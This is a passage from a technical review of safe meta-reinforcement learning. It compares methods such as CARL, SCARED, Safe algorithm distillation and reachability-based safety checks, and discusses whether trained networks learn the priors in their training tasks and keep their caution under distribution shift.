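The instinct network set *s* to a value between 0 and 1, so it could leave the policy's actions unchanged or replace them completely. Simulated evolution optimized this network and the policy's starting weights. Each agent scored higher the closer it came to its goals and lost 10 points for every step in a hazardous zone, including steps taken while learning.

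In a simple navigation task with four possible goals, agents with instincts took an average of 0.05 hazardous steps while learning, compared with 76 for an agent that started from scratch. Agents that evolved without an instinct network were just as safe, at 0.03, but often failed to get near the goal. The instincts therefore helped agents get near the goal but did not make them safer. The hazards were in the same places in every task, so agents that had evolved to avoid them did not have to find them again.

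*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes CARL, a system meant to make an agent behave like someone driving an unfamiliar rental car, slowly at first and then more freely. The agent first practises in a variety of simulators, where crashes do no harm, and an ensemble of networks learns to predict the outcome of each action. Because the agent doesn't know which simulator it is in, these predictions cover a range of outcomes.

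In the real task, CARL scores each plan by the worst half of its predicted outcomes, or subtracts a penalty for the predicted chance of a catastrophe. As new data narrows the predictions, the agent becomes less cautious. The tests included a wider car, larger balls for a robot hand to manipulate, and a pole-balancing task with poles up to three times as long as any in the sandbox tasks. CARL earned more reward with fewer failures than meta-learning and other baselines. It learned how uncertain to be from the sandbox tasks, but its caution came from the planning rule, which it used only in the real task.

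### Penalizing only the episodes that overspend

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCARED, a method that, unlike the two systems above, lets the user choose how much harm to allow. The agent is a transformer that learns in context from a history that includes how much harm it caused in earlier episodes.

The usual way to enforce a limit is to subtract a multiplier λ times the cost from the reward during training and adjust λ until the agent complies. A limit on each of 50 episodes would need 50 multipliers. The designer would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and if some training runs were shorter, the later multipliers would get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A single shared multiplier avoids these problems but would also penalize episodes already within the limit.

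SCARED uses one multiplier and applies it only to overspending. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} G_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C_k]-\delta\big)$$

and λ then changes in proportion to the result of the worst episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\, \max_k (\mathbb{E}[C_k]-\delta)\big)$$

Here η is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 5 and four episodes have costs of 12, 7, 4 and 3. The first two exceed the budget by 7 and 2, so the penalty is λ × (7 + 2), and λ rises by 7η. If the worst episode later has a cost of 4, λ falls by η. Because λ depends on the worst episode rather than the average, a long series of low-cost episodes can't make up for a high-cost first one.

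Moeini and colleagues prove that if this process converges, the resulting policy keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget and earns as much reward as any policy that does so. The proof relies on standard assumptions about constrained problems, and they do not prove that training always converges. Their implementation also uses the observed cost of single episodes in place of the expected costs in the formulas.

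The network receives the remaining budget as an input, which starts at δ in each episode and falls with every cost. Training draws a new budget for each task, from 1 to 15 in the smallest environment, so the budget is in effect a visible part of the task. One network can therefore learn different levels of caution, and the user can choose among them later.

### Moving the hazards from the centre to the edge

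The smallest environment, DarkRoom, is a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles and one goal. The agent starts in the centre and sees only its own position. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. The agent can find an obstacle only by stepping on it, so it has to use some of its budget to learn where the obstacles are. This works because hitting an obstacle does no lasting damage. If an obstacle were a trap, the agent would have no later episode in which to use what it had learned.

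Earlier tests of in-context learning often scattered the test goals among the training goals, so an agent could succeed by interpolating between tasks it knew. Moeini and colleagues instead placed most training goals and obstacles near the centre and most test ones near the edge. For a square at distance *d* from the centre, the placement weight was proportional to *e*<sup>−0.5*d*</sup> in training and *e*<sup>0.5*d*</sup> in testing. An obstacle was therefore about one-seventh as likely four squares from the centre as at the centre in training, but about seven times as likely in testing. An agent that relied on its training prior would expect the outer squares to be fairly safe.

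The paper also proves that the training and test layouts stop overlapping as the parameter set to 0.5 grows without limit. At 0.5 they overlap, so the agent had practised with some obstacles near the edge. A later section covers broader evidence on new situations.

Two navigation environments, with a simulated point robot and a car, had the same shift from centre to edge. Two more used running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, with new target speeds within the training range.

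SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all of these environments, and it outperformed every baseline:

- *Safe algorithm distillation*, or Safe AD, is a transformer that imitates the learning histories of an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm. It came close to SCARED in DarkRoom, though it adapted more slowly. In the navigation tasks its return improved but its cost did not fall, and with Ant its cost rose while its return declined.
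- SafeMeta, which updates its weights in each new task, earned high returns with the running robots but did not reduce its violations.
- MAML with a cost penalty, which also updates its weights, did not become both safe and successful in any environment.

SCARED also achieved higher returns with larger budgets, as intended. Its highest episode cost closely followed the budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. None of the baselines responded consistently to changes in the budget.

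The agent needed a long memory, which makes sense if it has to remember where it hit something. Moeini and colleagues also varied the size of the network and compared their multiplier with the usual set of multipliers. They didn't vary the share of dangerous tasks, so their results support the objective but don't show how much the choice of tasks contributed. SCARED has no equivalent of worst-fraction task sampling, but the two could presumably be combined.

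### Teaching by example under different budgets

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, followed up this work and came closer to testing what training data can do by itself. They kept Safe AD's imitation objective, which contains no penalty for cost, and redesigned the histories that it imitates. A hand-written *teacher* produced the new histories as follows:

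1. The program draws a task and a starting budget, and the teacher plays a series of episodes.
2. The teacher searches until its first reward shows where the goal is. With the running robots, it speeds up until its first cost shows that it has passed a hidden speed limit.
3. From then on, it uses the best behaviour it knows whose cost fits the remaining budget.
4. The student, a transformer, learns to predict each of the teacher's actions from the history, the remaining budget and the reward still to come.

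The teacher searches more when it has more budget left. In DarkRoom, now a 13 × 13 grid with 50 obstacles, it tries a new move with probability 0.1 + 0.9*B*/15, where *B* is the remaining budget. This means it always tries one with a budget of 15, but only 40 percent of the time with 5 and 10 percent with none left. Otherwise it usually waits, and it never repeats a move that had a cost. It uses only information that the student will also have, so the student can in principle learn the same rule.

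Kwon and colleagues collected two sets of histories. In one, the teacher always started with the largest budget, so small budgets appeared only after it had done damage. In the other, the starting budget varied evenly over the whole range. To compare the sets, the team divided the possible combinations of remaining budget and future reward into 400 cells. In DarkRoom, the fixed-budget histories covered 179 cells and the varied ones covered all 400.

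Varied budgets raised Safe AD's return in all five environments but lowered its cost in only two. In DarkRoom, return rose from 0.73 to 0.89, average cost per episode fell from 4.7 to 3.9, and the share of episodes over budget fell by 8.5 percentage points. In HalfCheetah, return rose from 170 to 207 and cost fell from 4.5 to 3.7. The car reached its goal in 49 percent of its last episodes, up from 24 percent, but its cost rose from 13.2 to 14.8. Return and cost also both rose for Ant and the point robot.

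Wider coverage made the student more capable everywhere but safer only in some places. The test used varied budgets, which put students trained only on the largest budget at a disadvantage. Kwon and colleagues also didn't train a student on a teacher that ignores its budget, so we can't tell how much the budget-dependent search helped.

Copying a safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student either. The team had a strong and a weak version of each teacher, and the strong one went over budget less often in every environment. With the running robots, however, students of the strong teacher went over budget far more often than students of the weak one:

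| Robot | Weak teacher over budget | Its student | Strong teacher over budget | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 25.6% | 17.3% | 12.3% | 29.8% |
| Ant | 12.5% | 27.2% | 7.3% | 48.0% |

This is likely because the strong teacher can run steadily just below the speed limit. A student that copies it with small errors would often cross the limit, while a student of a slower teacher has more room for error. In the other three environments, students of the strong teacher went over budget slightly less often.

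The design of the network also mattered, so training on the same data doesn't guarantee the same caution. The *Constrained Decision Transformer*, an older method, trained on the same histories as Safe AD but received its budget and target return once at the start of its input instead of at every step. Its average cost was 22 with HalfCheetah and 43 with Ant, compared with 3.7 and 5.6 for Safe AD. Kwon and colleagues didn't tune its settings separately, which may exaggerate the difference.

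### A correction after training

Kwon and colleagues then added a correction called A-Lag, which works while the agent is in use and leaves its weights unchanged. A small extra part of the network predicts the immediate cost *ĉ* of each action. The program multiplies the student's probability for each action by *e*<sup>−λ*ĉ*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. The multiplier λ starts at 0 in each new task. After every episode, it rises if the agent's cost was over the budget and falls if it was under.

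In DarkRoom, λ changes by the overspend divided by 15 and can't exceed 1. If the budget is 5 and an episode costs 11, λ goes from 0 to 0.4. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two actions, whose predicted costs are 1 and 0. The probability of the action with a cost of 1 then falls to 0.40 in the next episode.

| Environment | Return, Safe AD | Return, A-Lag | Cost, Safe AD | Cost, A-Lag | Over budget, Safe AD | Over budget, A-Lag |
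|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Point robot | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower return in four. The differences in cost for the point robot and HalfCheetah are small enough to be due to chance. With HalfCheetah, A-Lag went over budget more often than Safe AD, though by less each time. Across different mixes of strong and weak teachers, A-Lag had the lower cost in 16 of 25 comparisons.

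Some of the improvement didn't come from the correction. A-Lag's network was trained separately from Safe AD's, and in Ant its average cost was only 3.54 with the correction off (λ = 0). Turning the correction on raised the average cost to 4.08, although the agent went over budget less often. In the other four environments, the correction lowered the cost.

These results are a reason not to rely on training data alone. Safe AD was given its remaining budget at every step and trained on thousands of examples of how to respond, yet it went over budget in 12 to 36 percent of episodes. The DarkRoom student went over budget in 23 percent of episodes, compared with only about 5 percent for its teachers. The new test layouts may explain part of this gap. But a student that only imitates can learn how to correct for going over budget only from the histories, and a careful teacher rarely goes over,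 so it provides few examples of what to do afterwards.

The correction doesn't protect the first episode, when the agent has the least information about the task, because λ starts at 0. It also considers only the cost of the next step, so it doesn't discourage a low-cost action that leads towards a hazard. Kwon and colleagues mention another recent method, latent Q-barrier shielding, which reweights actions by their predicted future cost instead. They prove that a higher λ never raises the *predicted* cost after a given history, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to its budget.

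### A guarantee that starts from one safe policy

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, do prove such a guarantee, with high probability, for an agent that learns a new task. Their main assumptions are that the designers have a simulator in which violations do no harm, that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that a single policy is safe in every possible task, with some margin. Staying with the known lever is such a policy in the lever task, but no such policy exists if each action is a trap in some of the worlds.

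During training, the algorithm collects a set of representative tasks that covers nearly the whole distribution. It finds a good policy for each, along with the one policy that is safe in all of them, and records how much reward and harm to expect. In the new task it proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as a *candidate*.
2. In each run, it uses the candidate with a small probability α and the safe policy otherwise.
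3. If the observed results don't match the predictions, it discards the candidate and picks the next one.
4. If they do match, it gradually raises α towards 1.

The safe policy's margin limits how large α can be at first. Suppose safety scores range from −10 to 10, scores of at least 0 are acceptable, and the safe policy scores 2. Even if the candidate scores −10, the average is 2(1 − α) − 10α, which is acceptable for α up to 1/6. The paper's rule is stricter and would start α at about 1/11, minus an allowance for errors in the estimates.

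This guarantee also holds only on average. The algorithm chooses between the two policies at the start of each run, so in about one run in 11 the agent follows an untested policy the whole way through. That may be acceptable if a bad run only breaks plates, but not if it can destroy the kitchen.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples that the agent needs in the new task is proportional to

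$$\frac{N}{\xi^2\, \varepsilon^2\, (1-\gamma)^5}$$

where *N* is the number of representative tasks, ξ the safety margin, ε the reward that the final policy may give up, and γ the discount factor, which says how much each later reward counts relative to the one before. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower limit, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems.

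The factor *N* creates a dilemma for anyone choosing training tasks. If three numbers describe each task and the tasks are spread evenly, covering them at a resolution of 0.1 takes about a thousand representatives. Adding more kinds of danger to the training tasks therefore lengthens the agent's cautious phase. The guarantee also leaves out a small share of the distribution, which could easily include rare dangerous tasks.

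The experiment used a 7 × 7 grid in which random slips sometimes moved the agent in the wrong direction. The best route passed between two unsafe areas when slips were rare and followed the outer edge when they were common. The team obtained the safe policy by solving the version with the most slips. In ten test tasks, the new algorithm and all three baselines stayed safe on average, and the new algorithm had about half the regret of the best baseline.

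### Counting what the agent knows as part of its situation

An average cost limit lets an agent enter a dangerous state as long as it doesn't do so too often. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) instead requires safety at every step. The agent estimates the probability that it can stay out of unsafe states forever, which depends on both where it is and what it believes about the task.

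For example, a kitchen robot smells gas and finds two unmarked knobs. One shuts off the gas and the other opens it fully, and doing nothing also ends badly. In 70 percent of the robot's training kitchens, the left knob shuts off the gas, so turning the left knob has a *safety value* of 0.7 and turning the right one has a value of 0.3. If the robot has time to trace the pipes first, tracing them has a value of 1, because it will then know which knob to turn. Tracing the pipes changes the robot's posterior over which knob is safe, though the robot may end up in the same position in the kitchen.

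The safety value of an action is 0 if the agent is already in an unsafe state. Otherwise, it is the best safety value the agent could achieve after its next observation, averaged over everything it might observe. Li and colleagues prove that this rule holds for exact Bayesian beliefs over a finite set of tasks. Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't always converge, so they also define a version in which the run has a small fixed probability of ending after each step. With that change, the calculation always converges to a single answer.

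That change makes distant dangers count for less. If the run ends with probability 0.01 after each step, an action that is certain to cause an accident 500 steps later still has a safety value of 0.993. A safety check that blocks only actions with values below 0.99 would allow it.

Exact beliefs are too hard to compute for a realistic robot, so the working system uses a network that summarizes the history as a short list of numbers. One policy pursues reward and another pursues only safety. If the first policy chooses an action whose estimated safety value is too low, the program uses the second policy's action instead. The proofs don't cover these learned approximations.

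Li and colleagues tested the system on HalfCheetah with a speed limit. In one test the robot had to run forwards or backwards, and in the other it had to match an unknown target speed that could be above the limit. The system almost never broke the limit, and its returns were competitive. PEARL, the meta-learning method from an earlier section, broke the limit often. Adding an average cost limit to PEARL reduced the violations but didn't bring them close to zero.

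However, the speed limit was the same for every task in a given test, and only the goal varied. The robot didn't have to work out what was dangerous, so the experiments hardly tested the theory's main idea. The theory also suggests that oversampling a danger in the training tasks should make the safety check intervene more often. For example, if the left knob were the wrong one in 60 percent of the training kitchens, its safety value would be 0.4 instead of 0.7. Li and colleagues didn't test oversampling.

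### Where the caution comes from

The methods differ in how much they leave to the training tasks:

| Method | Tasks or data | Training objective | Check on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instincts | Same hazards in every task | Penalty for each hazardous step | Fixed network adjusts every action |
| CARL | Varied sandbox worlds | Prediction of outcomes and dangers | Planner gives extra weight to bad outcomes |
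| SCARED | Hidden hazards and varied budgets | Penalty for overspending | None |
| Safe AD | Histories from a budget-aware teacher | Imitation | None |
| A-Lag | Same histories as Safe AD | Imitation and cost prediction | Correction between episodes |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Representative tasks | One policy that is safe in all of them | Gradual mixing with the safe policy |
| Li and colleagues | Ordinary mix of tasks | Reward, with a minimum safety value | Safe action replaces a risky one |

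Only Safe AD relies on its data for all of its caution. SCARED also acts without a check, but its objective penalizes overspending directly.

Switching off a safety check shows how much caution the rest of the agent has learned. When Grbic and Risi removed the instinct network from their evolved agents, the number of hazardous steps rose from 0.05 to 8.6, still far below the 76 of an agent that started from scratch. With the evolved instinct network and an untrained policy, the number was 33, so the network couldn't keep the agent safe without a policy that had evolved alongside it.

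## Whether networks learn the prior built into their training tasks

A designer who uses training tasks to make an agent cautious assumes that the network learns roughly the prior those tasks imply. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) notes that this requires a network that can represent the Bayes-optimal policy and training that finds the best possible weights. Nobody can verify that training has found those weights for a large network, but on small problems researchers can compute the exact Bayesian answer and compare the network's output with it.

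### Networks next to exact Bayesian agents

Mikulik and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 on 14 small problems, each with episodes of 20 steps. In ten of them, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a sequence, such as a coin toss or a number drawn from a bell curve. In the other four, it chose between two levers with unknown payoffs.

Several problems differed only in their prior. One bag of coins had uniformly spread biases, another had mostly lopsided coins, and a third had coins that landed heads one time in six on average. In one lever problem, both levers' payoff rates came from the same distribution, while in another the first lever paid off two times in three on average and the second one time in three. A network could do well on all of these problems only by learning the right prior for each.

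The team trained ten networks on each problem, for 10 million steps on the prediction problems and 100 million on the levers. For the prediction problems, they measured the KL divergence between each network's predictions and the exact ones, summed over the episode. For the levers, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. The ten runs started out differently but converged on the same behaviour, and the networks continued to do well when episodes ran to 30 steps.

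Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal workings. They trained a small network to translate one agent's memory state into the matching state of the other, then checked whether the translated state produced the same output. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked very well. The other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks store more than they need, such as the order of heads and tails, which a Bayesian agent only counts. In the lever problems, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well, so a good match between states is weak evidence by itself, and the match between outputs matters more.

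None of the 14 problems contained a trap, since a bad pull never limited what the agent could do next. The comparison also averaged over 500 episodes, and a danger present in one task in 10,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of appearing in any of them. The experiment is good evidence that networks learn common features of a prior, but it provides very little evidence about whether they learn rare ones.

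Zintgraf and colleagues similarly found that VariBAD's return came close to the Bayes-optimal agent's in a grid that had a hidden goal but, again, no traps.

### How many different tasks a prior needs

In 2026, Aswadi and colleagues inferred a network's prior from the sequences it generates. Their method also works for training mixes with only a few tasks. They applied it to urns of coloured balls, linear relationships between numbers, and chains in which each symbol depends on the one before. For each family, they drew a fixed set of tasks from a broad distribution and trained a transformer only on that set.

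When the training set contained eight urns, the network's implicit prior matched those eight. As the number of urns grew, its posterior moved towards the one implied by the broad distribution, even though a prior limited to the training urns would have been optimal for the training objective. With 32 urns, the network behaved early in training as if any urn were possible, and later as if only the 32 it had seen were possible.

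A designer who builds eight dangerous kitchens could therefore get a robot that expects exactly those eight dangers. With thousands of varied kitchens, the robot might instead learn something general about danger, but nobody knows how many an acting agent would need. Aswadi and colleagues studied only prediction. Their method relies on mathematical conditions that they could not verify for real transformers. In one family, the posterior they recovered after unfamiliar prompts matched neither candidate.

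*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) takes a different approach to the shortage of tasks. In related methods, the same weights encode the prior and do the updating, so designers can't stop the prior from overfitting to a few tasks without also harming the updating. Rochussen and Fortuin's model keeps an explicit prior over a network's weights, separate from the part that updates it, and designers can fix some of that prior by hand. The model only makes predictions.

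### Distilling a chosen prior into a network

The most deliberate attempts to install a prior come from cognitive science. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, call their method *inductive bias distillation*. An inductive bias is whatever guides a learner beyond the examples it has seen. The method has three steps:

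1. The designers write down a prior as a program that generates tasks. Here the tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The program favoured languages with short descriptions.
2. They sample many tasks from it.
3. They meta-train a network on the samples.

For the third step they used *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which differs from the training loop used elsewhere in this subject. The program copies the network, trains the copy on one language in the ordinary way and tests it. It then adjusts the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. This produces starting weights that are well suited to further training.

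The network learned 56 languages it had not seen before from few examples, almost as well as a Bayesian program built for the purpose. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days per language, while the first network took at most two and a half minutes.

The network could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, far more than the Bayesian program could handle. Distillation made little difference to overall performance on this text. *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 19.67 with distillation and 19.75 without. The gap was wider for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, which scored 51.2 with distillation and 57.4 without. The distilled network also handled deeply nested phrases better, which fits the repetition rules in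 its prior.

In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) did the same with logical concepts such as "green or triangle". They sampled 10,000 concepts from a Bayesian model that favours short rules. In one test, the network saw nine labelled objects and then classified 16. Its answers accounted for 95 percent of the variation in people's answers and 92 percent of the variation in the Bayesian model's. An ordinary network gave every object the same probability, 0.52, so its answers accounted for none of the variation. However, this did not directly test whether the network had learned its own training prior, because the Bayesian model in the comparison assumed that 27 percent of labels were wrong, while 12 percent were wrong in the network's training tasks.

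*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes the idea further with a network trained only on artificial sequences from a designed prior, so it has to learn everything about natural language from its context window.

### Counters instead of a preference for simplicity

If distillation transfers the designers' prior, changing the prior should change what the network learns. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested this in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They generated 5,000 formal languages, with description lengths spread evenly from very short to long, and meta-trained some networks mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the complex ones. They followed McCoy and Griffiths in architecture and method.

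The networks then learned nine target languages from small samples. Both groups did about equally well, and much better than networks without meta-training. A learner that truly preferred complexity should have done worse, because it would tend to memorize "a, aa or aaa" instead of inferring "any number of a's".

Networks meta-trained only on a language such as "some a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's" did at least as well as those meta-trained on 5,000 languages, even though a prior with all its weight on one language should be disastrous for learning any other. Single languages that required no counting or matching, such as "any number of a's", gave no consistent benefit.

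Goodale and colleagues conclude that the networks learned reusable *mechanisms*, especially counters. To check, they repeated the training with a type of recurrent network that can't build counters, and meta-training no longer helped. However, they didn't look for counters inside the networks. Their "complex" mix also favoured medium complexity, since there is no upper limit to how complex a language can be.

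*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original networks, which McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained them for longer, the networks began to overfit in all 56 languages, most clearly where the test strings differed from the training strings. A Bayesian learner would normally resist overfitting.

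They also questioned the score, which considered only the 25 most common strings. For the language "some a's, then equally many b's", they checked how long a string could be before the network lost count:

| Training strings | Most a's in a training string | Score on common strings | Most a's counted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
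| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The Bayesian program learned the rule from 1,000 strings and can apply it to strings of any length. A perfect score on common cases hid a failure on rare ones, and anyone testing an agent for caution has to worry about the same problem.

### How much of this applies to agents with memory

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes two main ways to apply meta-learning to networks, each of which changes the biases of a different kind of learning. In the first, which includes MAML, a network learns a new task by changing its weights. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network trained with MAML differs from an ordinary one only in its starting weights, so these must somehow encode the bias. In the second, which includes the agents in most of the earlier sections, a network keeps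 its weights fixed and learns through memory.

This weakens the objection considerably. Well and colleagues object that the prior plays no part in the objective when the network learns a new language. An agent with memory has no such second objective, so the earlier argument from Bayes-filtered data applies to it. A known theorem lets us interpret MAML as learning a prior too, but as Goodale and colleagues note, that prior is whatever starting point suits the particular network and need not resemble the task distribution. Their result does not contradict that of Mikulik and colleagues.

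I think one lesson that carries over is that the same tasks can teach different networks different things. Goodale's second type of network gained nothing, and McCoy and Griffiths found that distillation worked less well with transformers. When Mikulik and colleagues limited how many past steps an agent could see, performance dropped sharply, and on some problems it never fully recovered. So a designer can't assume that a task mix that produced caution in one architecture will produce it in another.

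A network learns the mechanisms its training tasks require. Suppose 60 percent of new levers are traps and the agent gets no clues about which ones. The best policy is then never to pull a new lever. A network can follow that policy without estimating how common traps are, and it would score exactly as well as a network that had learned the prior. A designer who wants an agent to weigh evidence about danger therefore needs training tasks in which weighing that evidence improves the agent's score.

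### Why rare disasters are hard to learn from

Traps can be rare, which gives caution a further difficulty that coins and languages don't have. If the new lever is a trap in one task in 10,000, a million trials contain about 100 traps, and a batch of 1,000 trials has a 90 percent chance of containing none.

With a trap this rare, the ideal agent avoids the new lever only if the trap is terrible. Suppose it subtracts 200,000 from the reward. Trying the new lever then earns about 0 on average, compared with 10 for the known one. But in nine batches out of ten, trying it earns 20 and looks better. In a batch with one trap, the average for trying it drops to −180. Averaged over enough batches, the known lever is better. However, many training programs limit how far a single batch can move the weights, as Mikulik and colleagues did in their prediction problems. With such a limit, nine moderate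 pushes towards the new lever can outweigh one enormous push away from it, and the network then learns to pull it.

Oversampling helps here, since a million trials with ordinary traps in 60 percent of tasks contain 600,000 traps. Oversampling traps automatically is harder. The method of Greenberg and colleagues, which concentrates on the worst 1 percent of tasks, could at best raise the share of traps from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and only after it had sampled a trap or detected poor results on similar tasks.

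The network also has to fall into traps to learn about them, which does no harm in a simulator. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the exploration the finished agent should do from *meta-exploration*, which is trying out different tasks and strategies during training. Rewards lost in meta-exploration don't matter as long as it produces the data the network needs.

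An untrained network pulls levers at random, so at first it falls into nearly every trap. As it learns to avoid the new lever, it falls into fewer traps and so gets less of this evidence. Once it pulls the lever in only one task in 10,000, a million further tasks would produce about 60 falls on average if traps make up 60 percent of tasks, but only 0.01 if they make up one task in 10,000. From then on, almost nothing in training maintains the network's caution, and weight changes that help with other tasks could erode it. If the network started pulling the lever again during training, it would soon meet traps if they were common, but if they were rare, the developers might freeze its weights before it met one. They could guard against this by forcing some pulls in the simulator and training the network to predict the results, without counting those pulls towards its reward.

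### Caution that comes from failed training

An agent can also avoid exploring because its training went wrong. Norman and Clune (2023) describe how in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. Exploring increases reward only if the agent then makes good use of what it finds, which an untrained network can't yet do. Exploration therefore lowers its reward at first, so training discourages it, and the agent never gets the practice it needs to benefit from exploring.

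Suppose the lever task has no traps and the agent can let go of a bad lever, but 60 percent of new levers are bad. An ideal agent earns 13.7 by trying the new lever and then choosing the better one. An agent that tries it and then picks levers at random earns 8.95, less than the 10 it would earn by never trying. Early in training, the agent therefore learns to leave the new lever alone, even though an ideal agent with the same prior would try it.

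Norman and Clune observed this in a slot-machine problem where one arm always gave a known, above-average reward. The standard method, RL², earned 56.1, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3. Their own method earned 127.7. It trains one policy only to explore and another only to use the results, then combines them after training. More training did not fix the standard methods' poor results.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a transformer trained only to maximise reward did learn to explore a three-armed slot machine and beat Thompson sampling, but it did not explore when its context window was too short. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that agents with memory may struggle when exploration takes many steps and looks very different from ordinary good behaviour.

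When the goal is safety, this kind of failure is easy to mistake for success. An agent that leaves unknown levers alone may have learned that they are dangerous, or it may never have learned to use them. In the second case, its designers would have little idea when it might start pulling them. A simple check is to train the same network on a mix of tasks with no traps. If it still leaves unknown levers alone, the traps didn't cause its caution.

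### The experiment that is missing

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a network on a task distribution full of traps, or on a dogmatic one, and compares the network with the exact Bayesian solution. Among the closest studies, Mikulik and colleagues had exact solutions, but their tasks had no traps. Greenberg and colleagues used a task with a bridge over an abyss but had no exact solution for comparison. The exploding slot machine in the section on pessimistic agents involved both danger and exact calculation, but its agent was not a trained network.

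The lever task would be enough to settle whether networks learn the prior built into their training tasks. Its exact solutions are easy to compute, and networks like those of Mikulik and colleagues should be large enough. A first test would be to train ten networks at each of several trap shares and check whether they stop trying the new lever when the share reaches 50 percent. With a mentor in the task, they should start asking the mentor at 10 percent and stop asking at 90 percent. A mix with no traps would serve as the control.

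This test can't separate a prior from a habit, because networks trained on 60 and 99 percent traps should both refuse. A second test would add a warning light that the agent can read several times before it chooses. Each reading shows "on" with probability 0.8 if the lever is a trap and 0.2 if it is safe. Every "off" reading divides the odds of a trap by four, so the ideal agent pulls the lever after a certain number of them in a row:

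| Share of traps in training | Odds of a trap before any reading | "Off" readings before the ideal agent pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4 |

The number of readings a network needs before it changes its decision would show its implicit prior. If all the networks changed their decisions after one reading, or never did, they would have learned something other than the prior in their tasks. The same test could compare networks trained on rare traps with a huge penalty to networks trained on common traps without one. When the odds and penalties are matched, the ideal policies are identical, so any difference would come from the training.

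A third test would use the dogmatic mix, in which 90 percent of tasks punish any departure from the known lever. The program would occasionally force the agent to pull the new lever. If that pull brought a reward of 1, an exact Bayesian agent would rule out punishment in this task and keep pulling the new lever, while a network that had only learned a habit would go back to the known one. Training would have to include some forced pulls, and the test could then force pulls at steps where training never did.

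## Whether caution lasts in new situations and after a safe run

A network can lose its caution after deployment even if it has learned exactly the prior its designers intended. It may encounter a situation that never came up in training, or it may have so many safe experiences that it no longer predicts harm.

### Situations that training never produced

Meta-training scores a policy only on the histories that come up in training, so a policy can be Bayes-optimal on those histories and do anything on others. Suppose every unfamiliar switch in the training kitchens is red, and 60 percent of them are traps. One network learns to leave unfamiliar switches alone, and another learns to leave red switches alone. Both get the highest possible score, and more training in the same kitchens can't reveal the difference. In a kitchen with a blue switch, the second network may flip it immediately.

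Even when the task is familiar, the history of actions and observations can be new. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) assume that a network predicts like an exact Bayesian in environments drawn from its training prior. They train the network on random actions, but then use it to predict the results of a policy that explores deliberately. With four possible actions, random choice produces any given sequence of ten about once in a million attempts. A guardrail or planner that relies on a separately trained predictor could therefore be using histories that almost never appeared in the predictor's training.

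How much worse does a network get as its inputs move away from those in training? Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove a limit for networks that see some examples of an unknown numerical relationship and then predict the next value. They measure the *Bayes gap*, the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. In its simplest form, the limit is

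$$|\text{gap on new inputs} - \text{gap on training inputs}| \;\le\; 2(B_M + B_f)\,(L + \Lambda)\,W$$

*W* is the distance between the training and test inputs, measured as the average amount one set would have to move to match the other. *L* and Λ measure how sharply the ideal prediction and the network's prediction can change with a small change in the inputs. *B<sub>f</sub>* and *B<sub>M</sub>* are the largest sizes of the true values and the network's predictions.

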